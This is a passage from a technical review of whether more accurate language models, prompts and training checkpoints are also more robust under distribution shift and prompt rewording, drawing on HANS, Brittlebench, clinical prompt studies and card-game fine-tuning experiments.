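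The shortcut fails when the same words mean something different in another order. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on word overlap will label this pair as implied, but it can still do well on MNLI if such pairs are rare there. A second dataset, HANS, contains pairs that test for this shortcut and two related ones. It has only two labels, implied or not implied, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

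| Test | Example premise | Example hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mixed | Mixed | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, added phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
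| HANS, relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| HANS, joined nouns | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| HANS, passive sentence | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

In all the HANS rows, the right answer is "not implied". On similar pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, every run scored at least 93%. The runs therefore differed mainly in how often they relied on word overlap when it gave the wrong answer. On swapped sentences, the average of 19% is far below chance, so most runs relied on word overlap most of the time.

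The runs' MNLI scores also differ too little to be a good basis for choosing one. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 test examples. Even if all 100 runs were equally accurate on MNLI-like data, disagreement on the other 6.9% could spread their measured scores over about 0.9 percentage points. The observed range was 1.2 points, so much of it may be noise from the finite test set. If MNLI accuracy is unrelated to performance on swapped sentences among these runs, choosing the run with the highest MNLI score would give an average of 19% on swapped sentences. The best run scored 66%, so the average selection regret would be 47 points.

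McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The runs that handled word order better and the runs that relied on overlap lay in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. More varied training examples could help by making solutions that ignore word order fit the data less well.

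This result resembles the vertical lines that Wenzel and colleagues found for images, and it is strong evidence that models with nearly equal ID accuracy can differ in robustness. It is weaker evidence about the size of the problem in ordinary use, because HANS is designed to concentrate on sentences where the shortcut fails. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SQuAD with different random seeds, the models' average robustness across datasets did not differ substantially. The two results are compatible, since a shortcut that badly hurts accuracy on one kind of sentence may barely affect an average over many datasets.

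A run that does well on one OOD test may not do well on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found that, with ID performance held constant, scores on two OOD tests could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the language model.

### What the model has already seen

OOD data for a fine-tuned language model may still resemble text the model was pretrained on. Researchers often can't check this because the developer hasn't published the pretraining text. That text may even include the test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination.

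This makes comparisons between fine-tuned models and large general-purpose ones hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues compared small models fine-tuned on each BOSS task with GPT-3.5 prompted with a few examples from the ID dataset.

| ID test → OOD test | Fine-tuned, ID | GPT-3.5, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | GPT-3.5, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews → DynaSent (difficult short reviews) | 91 | 88 | 47 | 77 |
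| MNLI → ANLI | 89 | 68 | 36 | 49 |
| SQuAD → SearchQA | 93 | 83 | 37 | 64 |
| SQuAD → NewsQA (news articles) | 93 | 83 | 64 | 50 |
| Few-NERD → WNUT | 80 | 40 | 45 | 35 |

The fine-tuned model has the higher ID score in every row but the lower OOD score in the first three. Someone choosing by ID score would therefore choose the worse model for those three shifts, sometimes by a wide margin. However, GPT-3.5 might have done better on them partly because it had already seen the test data. Yuan and colleagues point out that only text newer than a model's pretraining data is certain to be new to it.

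*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided contamination by testing models on artificial formal languages, which have exact rules and measurable distances from one another. Models learned one language, either by fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt, and were then tested on five others at increasing distances from it. The two methods did about equally well on the new languages, and both did well only on the nearest one. In-context learning therefore has no general advantage under shift. Its lead on ordinary text may depend partly on the model's pretraining data, although artificial languages differ from real tasks in many other ways.

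Similar pretraining data could also explain why many fine-tuned language models fall on one line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models pretrained on different text collections followed a single accuracy trend on question answering. Image models with different pretraining data often follow different trends. The paper suggests that the text collections may have resembled one another more than the image collections did. If so, language models with less similar pretraining could follow separate trends.

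### Newer comparisons of base models

Unequal preparation also affects rankings on ordinary benchmarks, because one model may have seen many examples of a task in training and another very few. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference. They ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on the same training examples for each benchmark.

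Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after.

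This is good evidence that some base models are better starting points for almost any task, and that unequal preparation can hide this. It is only indirect evidence about robustness, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark. They did not fine-tune a model on one task's data and then test it on an unfamiliar version of that task. A base model could do well on both MNLI and ANLI when fine-tuned separately on each, yet fail on ANLI when fine-tuned only on MNLI.

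Work on pretraining has found trends closer to those in vision, though it measures loss instead of accuracy. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, pretrained 108 small models on the same text collection. The models had between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words, and differed in training length, batch size and other settings. Models with lower loss on the ID text also had lower loss on a separate collection of program code, and the relationship was almost linear.

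The shared pretraining data probably matter here. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the pretraining data determine how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture had little effect on that relationship. This supports the third view's emphasis on data and explains how the first view can hold among models with the same pretraining.

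The trend weakened when Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Python code, and pretraining loss did not reliably predict loss after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found a stronger correlation between how well base models predicted recent text before fine-tuning and how well they did on benchmarks afterward, with an average τ of 0.78. Their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and so varied much more in quality, which may be why the ranking stayed similar after fine-tuning. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51.

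## Are more accurate language models less sensitive to the prompt?

People can misspell words in a request to a language model, reorder the instructions or ask for another format without changing the right answer. The idea that accuracy brings stability under such changes can mean three things. More accurate models might change their answers less than weaker models do. A given model might change its answers least on the questions it answers most accurately. Or, for a given model, the prompts that give the highest accuracy might also be the least sensitive to rewording. The first claim matters to an engineer choosing a model, and the third to one writing a prompt.

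Some stability comes with accuracy automatically, as the 2p(1 − p) formula showed. To show that accuracy brings more than this, a study has to find more stability than independent answers would have at the same accuracy.

### Comparing models

Romanou and colleagues tested the widest range of changes. In their benchmark, Brittlebench, they altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

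| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Characters added at start or end | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
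| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest average drop in accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B the largest, but the order in between is irregular. GPT-5 had high accuracy on the original questions, yet its accuracy fell more than that of three open models. Qwen3 8B lost more than the 4B version, mainly because of added characters. The most damaging word-level change lowered each model's accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so the commercial models had little or no advantage there.

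These drops don't allow for differences in accuracy, but the benchmark's brittleness score does. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that a model answers correctly, and p is its overall accuracy, the score for one test is

brittleness = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / p(1 − p).

The score is 0 if rewording never changes whether an answer is right, and close to 1 if correctness is independent across wordings. This makes it nearly the same as one minus kappa, the chance-corrected agreement described earlier. The score was about a half for most of the open models and somewhat more than a quarter for the commercial ones, which suggests the commercial models are steadier than their accuracy alone implies. This is good evidence for the first claim, but it includes only two commercial models, and the score did not fall with size among the open models. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt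 only once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts as sensitivity.

A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes may be small, since even a swap between two adjacent models counts. Adding quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no solved examples.

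Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy much more clearly than robustness. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, it corrected wrong answers 2.4 times as often as it introduced new errors. But its average drop in accuracy under three damaging word-level changes shrank only from 2.79 points to 2.38. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both models date from 2025, so these results don't show how newer models that reason at length respond to such changes.

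Small models differ much more. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters four differently worded prompts for each of five tasks. They measured the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the prompts. Size did not predict the spread. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the tasks, and none was statistically significant.

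They didn't test whether accuracy predicts the spread, but their results for five of the models allow a rough check on two tasks, judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) and sorting news items by topic (AG News). The accuracies below are averages over three prompts that keep the instruction next to the text.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 spread | AG News accuracy | AG News spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
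| Gemma-3-4B | 92.3% | 45.6 points | 78.7% | 49.4 points |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.1% | 8.4 | 81.8% | 37.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 9.6 | 89.2% | 23.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4% | 50.0 | 73.9% | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.2% | 27.0 | 74.7% | 53.6 |

On AG News, the most accurate model also had the smallest spread. On SST-2, Gemma and Phi were almost equally accurate, but Gemma's spread was more than five times as large. The difference came mostly from the fourth prompt, which moves the instruction away from the text. Gemma's accuracy on that prompt was 48.8%, about the same as guessing, while Phi's was 86.0%. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that when the text is a lone sentence, the prompt may not make clear whether to classify it or continue it. The same change made little difference on the two reasoning tasks. Stability on one task is also a poor guide to stability on another. Mistral had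 the largest SST-2 spread of these five models but the smallest spread of all ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 1.4 points.

In one study of models that write code, the more accurate models tended to be more sensitive to the prompt. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, rewrote Python programming problems in the voices of developers with different moods and personalities, and tested 14 models. The rank correlation between AUC-E, a score that is higher for steadier models, and the share of problems solved was −0.433. With p = 0.122 and a 95% interval from −0.875 to 0.249, the data are also compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one.

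Part of the negative trend may be a floor effect. The weakest model solved only 2.9% of the problems, so rewording could hardly lower its score. Even if its results on two wordings were independent, it would get only about 6% of the problems right with one wording and wrong with the other. Ma and colleagues found that the smallest models in their sample had low scores that barely changed with the prompt.

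A floor effect doesn't explain every case. AUC-E is a weighted sum whose weights add up to two thirds, so a perfectly steady model scores 0.67, and multiplying a score by 1.5 gives the average stability. By this measure, rewording changed the score of Python-Code-13b, which solved 28% of the problems, by about 9 points per problem. It changed the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7b, which solved 82%, by about 40 points. If each model's answers to different wordings were independent, the changes would be about 41 points for Python-Code-13b and 30 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7b. The stronger model was therefore less steady even after a rough allowance for accuracy. One possible cause is that it had seen the original wording in training.

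In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four models on many tasks and tested them on others. To deal with the floor effect, Sadrieh left out questions that a model got wrong under every phrasing, since these look perfectly stable even though the model can't answer them. On the remaining questions, the lowest variance across phrasings was about 0.06 for the small models and under 0.03 for the 8-billion-parameter ones. The larger models were also mostly more accurate, so the results don't show that they are more stable than their accuracy would explain.

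*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a similar trend for paraphrases: stronger models generally keep more of their accuracy under a strict test of consistency. The share of questions that a model gets right under at least one phrasing exceeds its ordinary accuracy, and this gap is widest for models of middling accuracy. Chance alone would produce this pattern. If a model's answers to five phrasings were independent, the gap would be 31 percentage points at 10% accuracy, 47 at 50% and 10 at 90%.

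A clinical study provides enough data for a direct correction. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, gave three models two yes-or-no tasks based on medical records. One task is to decide whether a record contains the information needed to carry out an instruction, and the other is to decide whether clinicians would accept an answer. The flip rates are averages over three paraphrases of the prompt. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming the models are as accurate with the paraphrases as with the original prompt.

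| Task | Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Flips expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fits record | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% | 7.8% | 28.6% | 0.73 |
| Instruction fits record | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% | 24.9% | 45.3% | 0.45 |
| Instruction fits record | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3% | 30.9% | 46.5% | 0.33 |
| Answer acceptable | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% | 8.9% | 43.5% | 0.80 |
| Answer acceptable | Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7% | 22.9% | 47.7% | 0.52 |
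| Answer acceptable | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% | 45.3% | 48.7% | 0.07 |

On both tasks, κ rises with accuracy, as the first claim predicts. But on a third task, identifying the type of multiple sclerosis from a doctor's notes, GPT-OSS-20B was the most accurate model at 87.3% and changed 17.1% of its answers, while Haiku had 83.3% accuracy and changed only 7.3%. Each result comes from 50 records, so small differences may be due to chance.

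### Comparing questions

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report a much stronger link between performance and stability. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding and creative writing, and had one model write ten variants of each. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third graded every answer from 1 to 100. For each instruction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of its 11 grades and fitted the line

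mean grade = 93.60 − 1.083 × SD,

with an R² of 0.70. They call this a scaling law and conclude that better-performing prompts are more robust. But each point on their plot is one instruction together with all its variants, so the line compares different tasks. It doesn't show that the best wording of a given task is also the steadiest.

The grading scale could produce much of this link by itself. Grades between 1 and 100 with mean μ can't have an SD above √((μ − 1)(100 − μ)), and this limit shrinks as the mean approaches 100. Suppose all instructions were equally sensitive, with each SD the same fraction of its limit, and the means ran evenly from 60 to 95. A straight line fitted to the means would then account for about 92% of the variation in SD. An SD estimated from eleven grades has a typical error of about a fifth, which would lower that figure to roughly 50%.

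However, the limit can't explain how steep the line is.

| Mean grade | SD on the fitted line | Largest possible SD |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3 | 29.8 |
| 80 | 12.6 | 39.7 |
| 70 | 21.8 | 45.5 |
| 60 | 31.0 | 48.6 |

As the mean grade falls from 90 to 70, the SD on the line grows more than sixfold, while the limit grows by only about half. A likely reason is that the mean and the SD come from the same 11 grades, so a few bad answers lower the mean and raise the SD. Suppose the model could answer every instruction equally well, but six of the 11 wordings lowered the grade by an amount that varied from one instruction to the next. The points would then lie exactly on a line with a slope of about −1.1, almost the slope Xie and colleagues found. In that case, sensitivity would lower the average, rather than high performance causing stability. A cleaner test would compare the grade for the original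 wording with the SD of the grades for the other ten.

The grading method also adds to the spread. The grading prompt requires the model to use the whole scale and to give different grades even for subtle differences. It includes only the original instruction, although some variants add irrelevant background or make the request vaguer, so an answer that suits a vaguer request could lose marks.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested a related idea for right-or-wrong answers, that a model is more stable on questions where it is more confident. For one small medical model, the rank correlation between confidence and stability was only 0.204 (p = 0.056).

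### Comparing prompts for one model

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested whether more accurate prompts are less sensitive to paraphrasing. They wrote several versions of a prompt for Llama 3 70B and measured each version's accuracy and its flip rate under three paraphrases. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some of the most accurate ones were unstable. Choosing the most accurate prompt would therefore not reliably have given them a stable one.

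They then used a language model to improve prompts automatically, either for accuracy alone or for accuracy and stability together. Across nine combinations of model and task, including stability in the goal lowered the flip rate in eight and lowered accuracy in seven. The cost varied widely:

- For Claude Haiku 4.5, judging whether answers were acceptable, the flip rate fell from 8.9% to 1.8% and accuracy from 68.0% to 65.3%.
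- For Llama 4 Maverick, judging whether instructions fitted the record, the flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. On a yes-or-no task, a prompt can achieve this sort of stability by making the model give the same answer to almost everything.

Xie and colleagues also rewrote prompts, adding technical terms and explicit instructions. The grades varied less in all six kinds of task, and in four of them, including coding and logic puzzles, the mean grade rose. In creative writing, however, the mean fell from 78.9 to 72.6 as the SD fell from 9.1 to 4.3, and the mean for health questions fell by a smaller amount. The limit on the SD can't explain these two cases, because lower means allow larger SDs. More specific prompts can evidently make the quality of answers more consistent without improving it.

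Sadrieh's results help to explain why a prompt's average accuracy is such a poor guide to its stability. If prompt A works only on the first half of a test's questions and prompt B only on the second half, both have 50% accuracy, yet switching between them changes the result on every question. To measure this effect, Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst prompts' average scores with the average gap between the best and worst scores on single questions. The two gaps would be equal if the same prompts were best and worst on every question, but the gap between average scores was on average only 46% of the gap on single questions. The remaining 54% reflects prompts that suit some questions and not others, and choosing the prompt with the best average can't remove it.

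### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using the model's written answer. Other methods search the text for an exact string and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared such methods with using a language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

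The scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 points with probability-based scoring and half a point with the language-model judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the ordinary scoring software recognises equivalent expressions.

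Karmakar and Chatterjee found the same kind of problem in their own software. When they asked models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, accuracy appeared to fall from 70–90% to 10–20%. Their scoring rule checked only the start of the response and the start of its last line. Changing the rule recovered most of the lost accuracy. They left that prompt out of their spread figures.

Still, better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had human graders check the answers to 300 of the questions. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the figure was 48%. A question counts even if only one of its 12 answers differs from the rest, but these results show that individual answers can change while accuracy stays nearly constant.

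The argument also applies better to some prompt changes than to others. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. Their finding fits the small effect of paraphrasing on most models in Brittlebench, but it doesn't explain why the most damaging word-level changes to the question lowered every model's score by about 6.5 points or more.

Sadrieh found the opposite effect. Probability-based scoring made models look less sensitive to the prompt than scoring the text they wrote, because choosing from a list of options is easier than producing an answer. Scoring text by its overlap with a reference answer may exaggerate sensitivity, although the outputs Sadrieh inspected were in the expected format. The right scoring method depends on how the answers will be used. A correct reply in an unexpected format does little harm if a person reads it, but it fails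 if a program reads only the first letter.

Models can also be compared using the judged scores on ARC-Challenge, which remove most of the scoring problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two weakest models had about 83% accuracy and an SD of about 1 point across the templates. The two strongest were steadier, with about 96% accuracy and an SD of about 0.4 points. But if correctness varied independently from one template to the next, the SD would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is accuracy, and this falls by nearly half between 83% and 96%. Higher accuracy alone could therefore account for most of the difference in SD.

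## Is the most accurate language-model checkpoint the most robust?

Comparisons between models, or between prompts, don't show which checkpoint of a single training run an engineer should keep. Among image classifiers, longer training mostly raised accuracy on shifted data, but validation accuracy was little help in ranking nearly tied checkpoints. Fewer studies have tracked language models through a run. In some of those runs, out-of-distribution accuracy fell for most of fine-tuning while in-distribution accuracy kept rising.

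### A card game with a changed rule

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on a card game. The model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13. For an ace (1), a 3, a king and a 6, a correct answer in training is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. In the OOD test the king counts as 13, so the model must write a different equation, such as (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24.

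Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen, then declined. In-distribution (ID) accuracy kept rising and ID test loss kept falling, so an engineer looking only at ID results would not have noticed the decline. The table gives scores from one of the runs.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| 300 | 37.2% | 16.2% |
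| 500 | 45.7% | 10.7% |
| 700 | 58.1% | 10.3% |
| 900 | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| 1,200 | 76.1% | 4.7% |

The checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy had the lowest OOD accuracy. Across the 12 checkpoints with published scores, the correlation between the two accuracies is −0.95. The correlation is weaker, at −0.56, in a Qwen run with 16 published checkpoints, where ID accuracy rose from 20% to 68% and OOD accuracy fell from 20% to 13%.

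The model seems to get better at finding equations, which helps under either rule, while increasingly treating every face card as 10, which hurts only under the new one. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, OOD accuracy rose even though the loss on the correct OOD answers was already getting worse. Jin and colleagues explain that the model made more mistakes converting the cards to numbers, but found a valid equation more often when it converted them correctly. After OOD accuracy peaked, the conversion mistakes outweighed the better arithmetic.

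They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. This restored part of the lost OOD accuracy but lowered ID accuracy somewhat. Their explanation is that a hand of cards often has several solutions, and SFT raises the probability of the one equation in the training data, which lowers the probability of the others. RL rewards any correct equation.

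### A peak picked from the test scores

The size of the loss depends on how the researchers chose the early checkpoint. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They evaluated checkpoints at regular intervals, chose the one with the highest OOD accuracy, and then used the same score to measure how much accuracy the model lost afterwards.

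| Model | OOD accuracy at the early peak | At the end of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

The checkpoint with the highest of many noisy scores is usually less accurate than its score suggests, because it tends to have been lucky on the test questions. Chang and colleagues measured this in 75 SFT runs on other tasks. In each run, they picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other half.

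The card-game test has only 234 questions, so a score of 17.5% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Llama peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140, but the checkpoints saved just before and after it scored 15.8% and 15.0%. The ten scores from checkpoint 60 to checkpoint 150 average 15.6%, which is probably a better estimate of the model's OOD accuracy at that stage. With that average, Llama's loss shrinks from 8.5 points to 6.6, which is still too large to attribute to chance. Qwen's loss is much less certain because the 2.6 points in the table amount to six questions.

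The correction matters more for the claim that RL rarely does better than the best SFT checkpoint. After RL, Llama scored 15.4%, almost exactly the SFT average for the period around the peak. The comparison was biased against RL because it compared one RL result with the luckiest of many SFT results.

Jin and colleagues also tested the card-game models on five unrelated benchmarks, including science and common-sense questions. These results avoid the problem because the benchmarks apparently played no part in choosing the early checkpoint. Llama's average score was 55.6% at the early checkpoint, 45.4% at the end of SFT and 51.4% after RL. Qwen's was 70.2%, 67.2% and 68.6%. Between the early checkpoint and the last one, Llama's average therefore fell by 4.2 percentage points and Qwen's by 1.6.

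### From cards to general benchmarks

A game with one changed rule is a narrow test, so Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on worked solutions to maths problems. The ID tests were six sets of maths and reasoning problems. The OOD tests covered science, general knowledge, following instructions, safety and truthfulness. The table gives two ID scores. The first is the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts (4 to 16, depending on the test), and the second is the average accuracy of single attempts.

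| Model | Score | "OOD-max" | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ID, any attempt correct | 59.68 | 62.47 | 62.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ID, single attempts | 36.53 | 37.81 | 43.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | OOD | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | ID, any attempt correct | 48.45 | 51.04 | 50.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | ID, single attempts | 26.65 | 25.65 | 27.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | OOD | 46.36 | 41.98 | 43.57 |

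"OOD-max" is their label for the checkpoint with the best OOD result, but its scores match those they report elsewhere for the models before any fine-tuning. The table therefore compares each fine-tuned model with its starting point. Unlike in the card game, OOD accuracy did not rise early in fine-tuning. Lucky selection of a checkpoint is less of a concern here because the starting model is a natural baseline. The 3B model's average on four of the OOD tests fell steadily, from 58.2% before fine-tuning to 53.4% at checkpoint 200, 50.5% at checkpoint 600 and 48.5% at checkpoint 2,400.

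An engineer who chose between the two versions of the 7B model by ID score would gain 2.8 points on the first ID measure but lose 4.2 points of OOD accuracy. About 85% of that OOD loss came from the tests of instruction following, truthfulness and safety. Scores on the three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1.5 points each, so the model's ability to reason in other fields changed little.

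The 3B model is weaker evidence against selecting by accuracy. Its ID score rose when one correct answer among several attempts was enough, but fell by a point on single attempts. Selecting by single-attempt accuracy would have kept the original model, which was also more robust.

### Training on a single prompt

One reply to these results is that the training examples are at fault. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, point out that every card-game training prompt contains the same sentence about face cards. Because the sentence never changes, a model can ignore it and do just as well on the training data, which makes this effectively a shortcut feature.

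They tested this with a fake version of the game, in which the prompt gives a new rule but the program still scores answers by the old one. A model that ignores the stated rule should do well. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned in the usual way, solved 71% of hands under the original rule and 68% in the fake version. When the program scored by the rule in the prompt, with face cards worth 5, it solved none. The model could still do the arithmetic but no longer used the rule it was given. (Qwen-2.5-7B behaved differently. It solved 23% of hands under the new rule and 1% in the fake version.)

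Lin and colleagues then varied the face-card values across the training prompts, stating the values in each one. They also tried replacing the bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows the share of hands that Llama solved.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% |
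| Worked reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% |

Varied prompts solved most of the problem when face cards were worth 5, but they raised accuracy only to 6% on the rule that Jin and colleagues used. That rule changes an instruction and also introduces the numbers 11 to 13, which never occur in the training games. The fixed prompt explains only the failure to follow the changed instruction. Handling the unfamiliar numbers required worked reasoning, which raised accuracy to 86% even without varied prompts.

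The worked examples came from another model that had been trained with RL on the game, so the result doesn't show that SFT can work without any RL. Lin and colleagues also reported, for each method, the checkpoint with the best average over all the tests, including the OOD ones. This makes every method's results look better, but it can't explain a gap between 0% and 89%.

Across these five ways of training, ranking the models by ID accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the 11, 12, 13 rule. The same is true of the five Qwen models in the study. Jin and colleagues found the opposite relationship within a single answers-only run on the same game. A better way of training can raise both accuracies, while more steps of a narrow one raise ID accuracy but lower the other.

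When models are trained in different ways, choosing the one with the highest accuracy on the original task can mean choosing a less robust one. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Lin and colleagues renamed the four movement commands in the test prompts. Qwen trained with fixed command names scored 98% on the original puzzles and 0% with every set of new names. When trained with varied names, it scored 91% on the original puzzles and between 84% and 92% with new names.

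Ordinary validation data can't reveal this failure because the validation prompts use the same fixed wording as the training prompts. An engineer could detect it with little extra work by rewording the instructions in some of the validation prompts and scoring each checkpoint on those as well.

### A dip that longer training reverses

The other reply is that researchers sometimes stop training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, maths scores had risen a lot, but scores in other fields had risen only a little or fallen. When they trained for eight passes, several of the scores in other fields dipped early, then recovered and finished above where they had started.

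| Test | Before SFT | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths, ID) | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| AIME24 (competition maths, ID) | 14.7% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% |

In a run like this, choosing the checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy works well for most purposes, since the late checkpoints are the best on maths and on the other tasks. The lowest out-of-distribution scores come early, when maths accuracy is also well below its final level.

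Ren and colleagues also compared three training schedules, each with 640 weight updates.

| Schedule | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, eight passes, large batches | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| 2,500 examples, eight passes, small batches | 94.9% | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 examples, one pass, small batches | 92.9% | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |

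The schedules rank in the same order on both maths tests as on the programming and science tests. But the first and last are only 2.2 points apart on MATH500, compared with 16.5 in science. On AIME24, a much harder maths test, they are 18 points apart. When most models score above 90% on an ID test, a harder test in the same subject may be a better guide to robustness.

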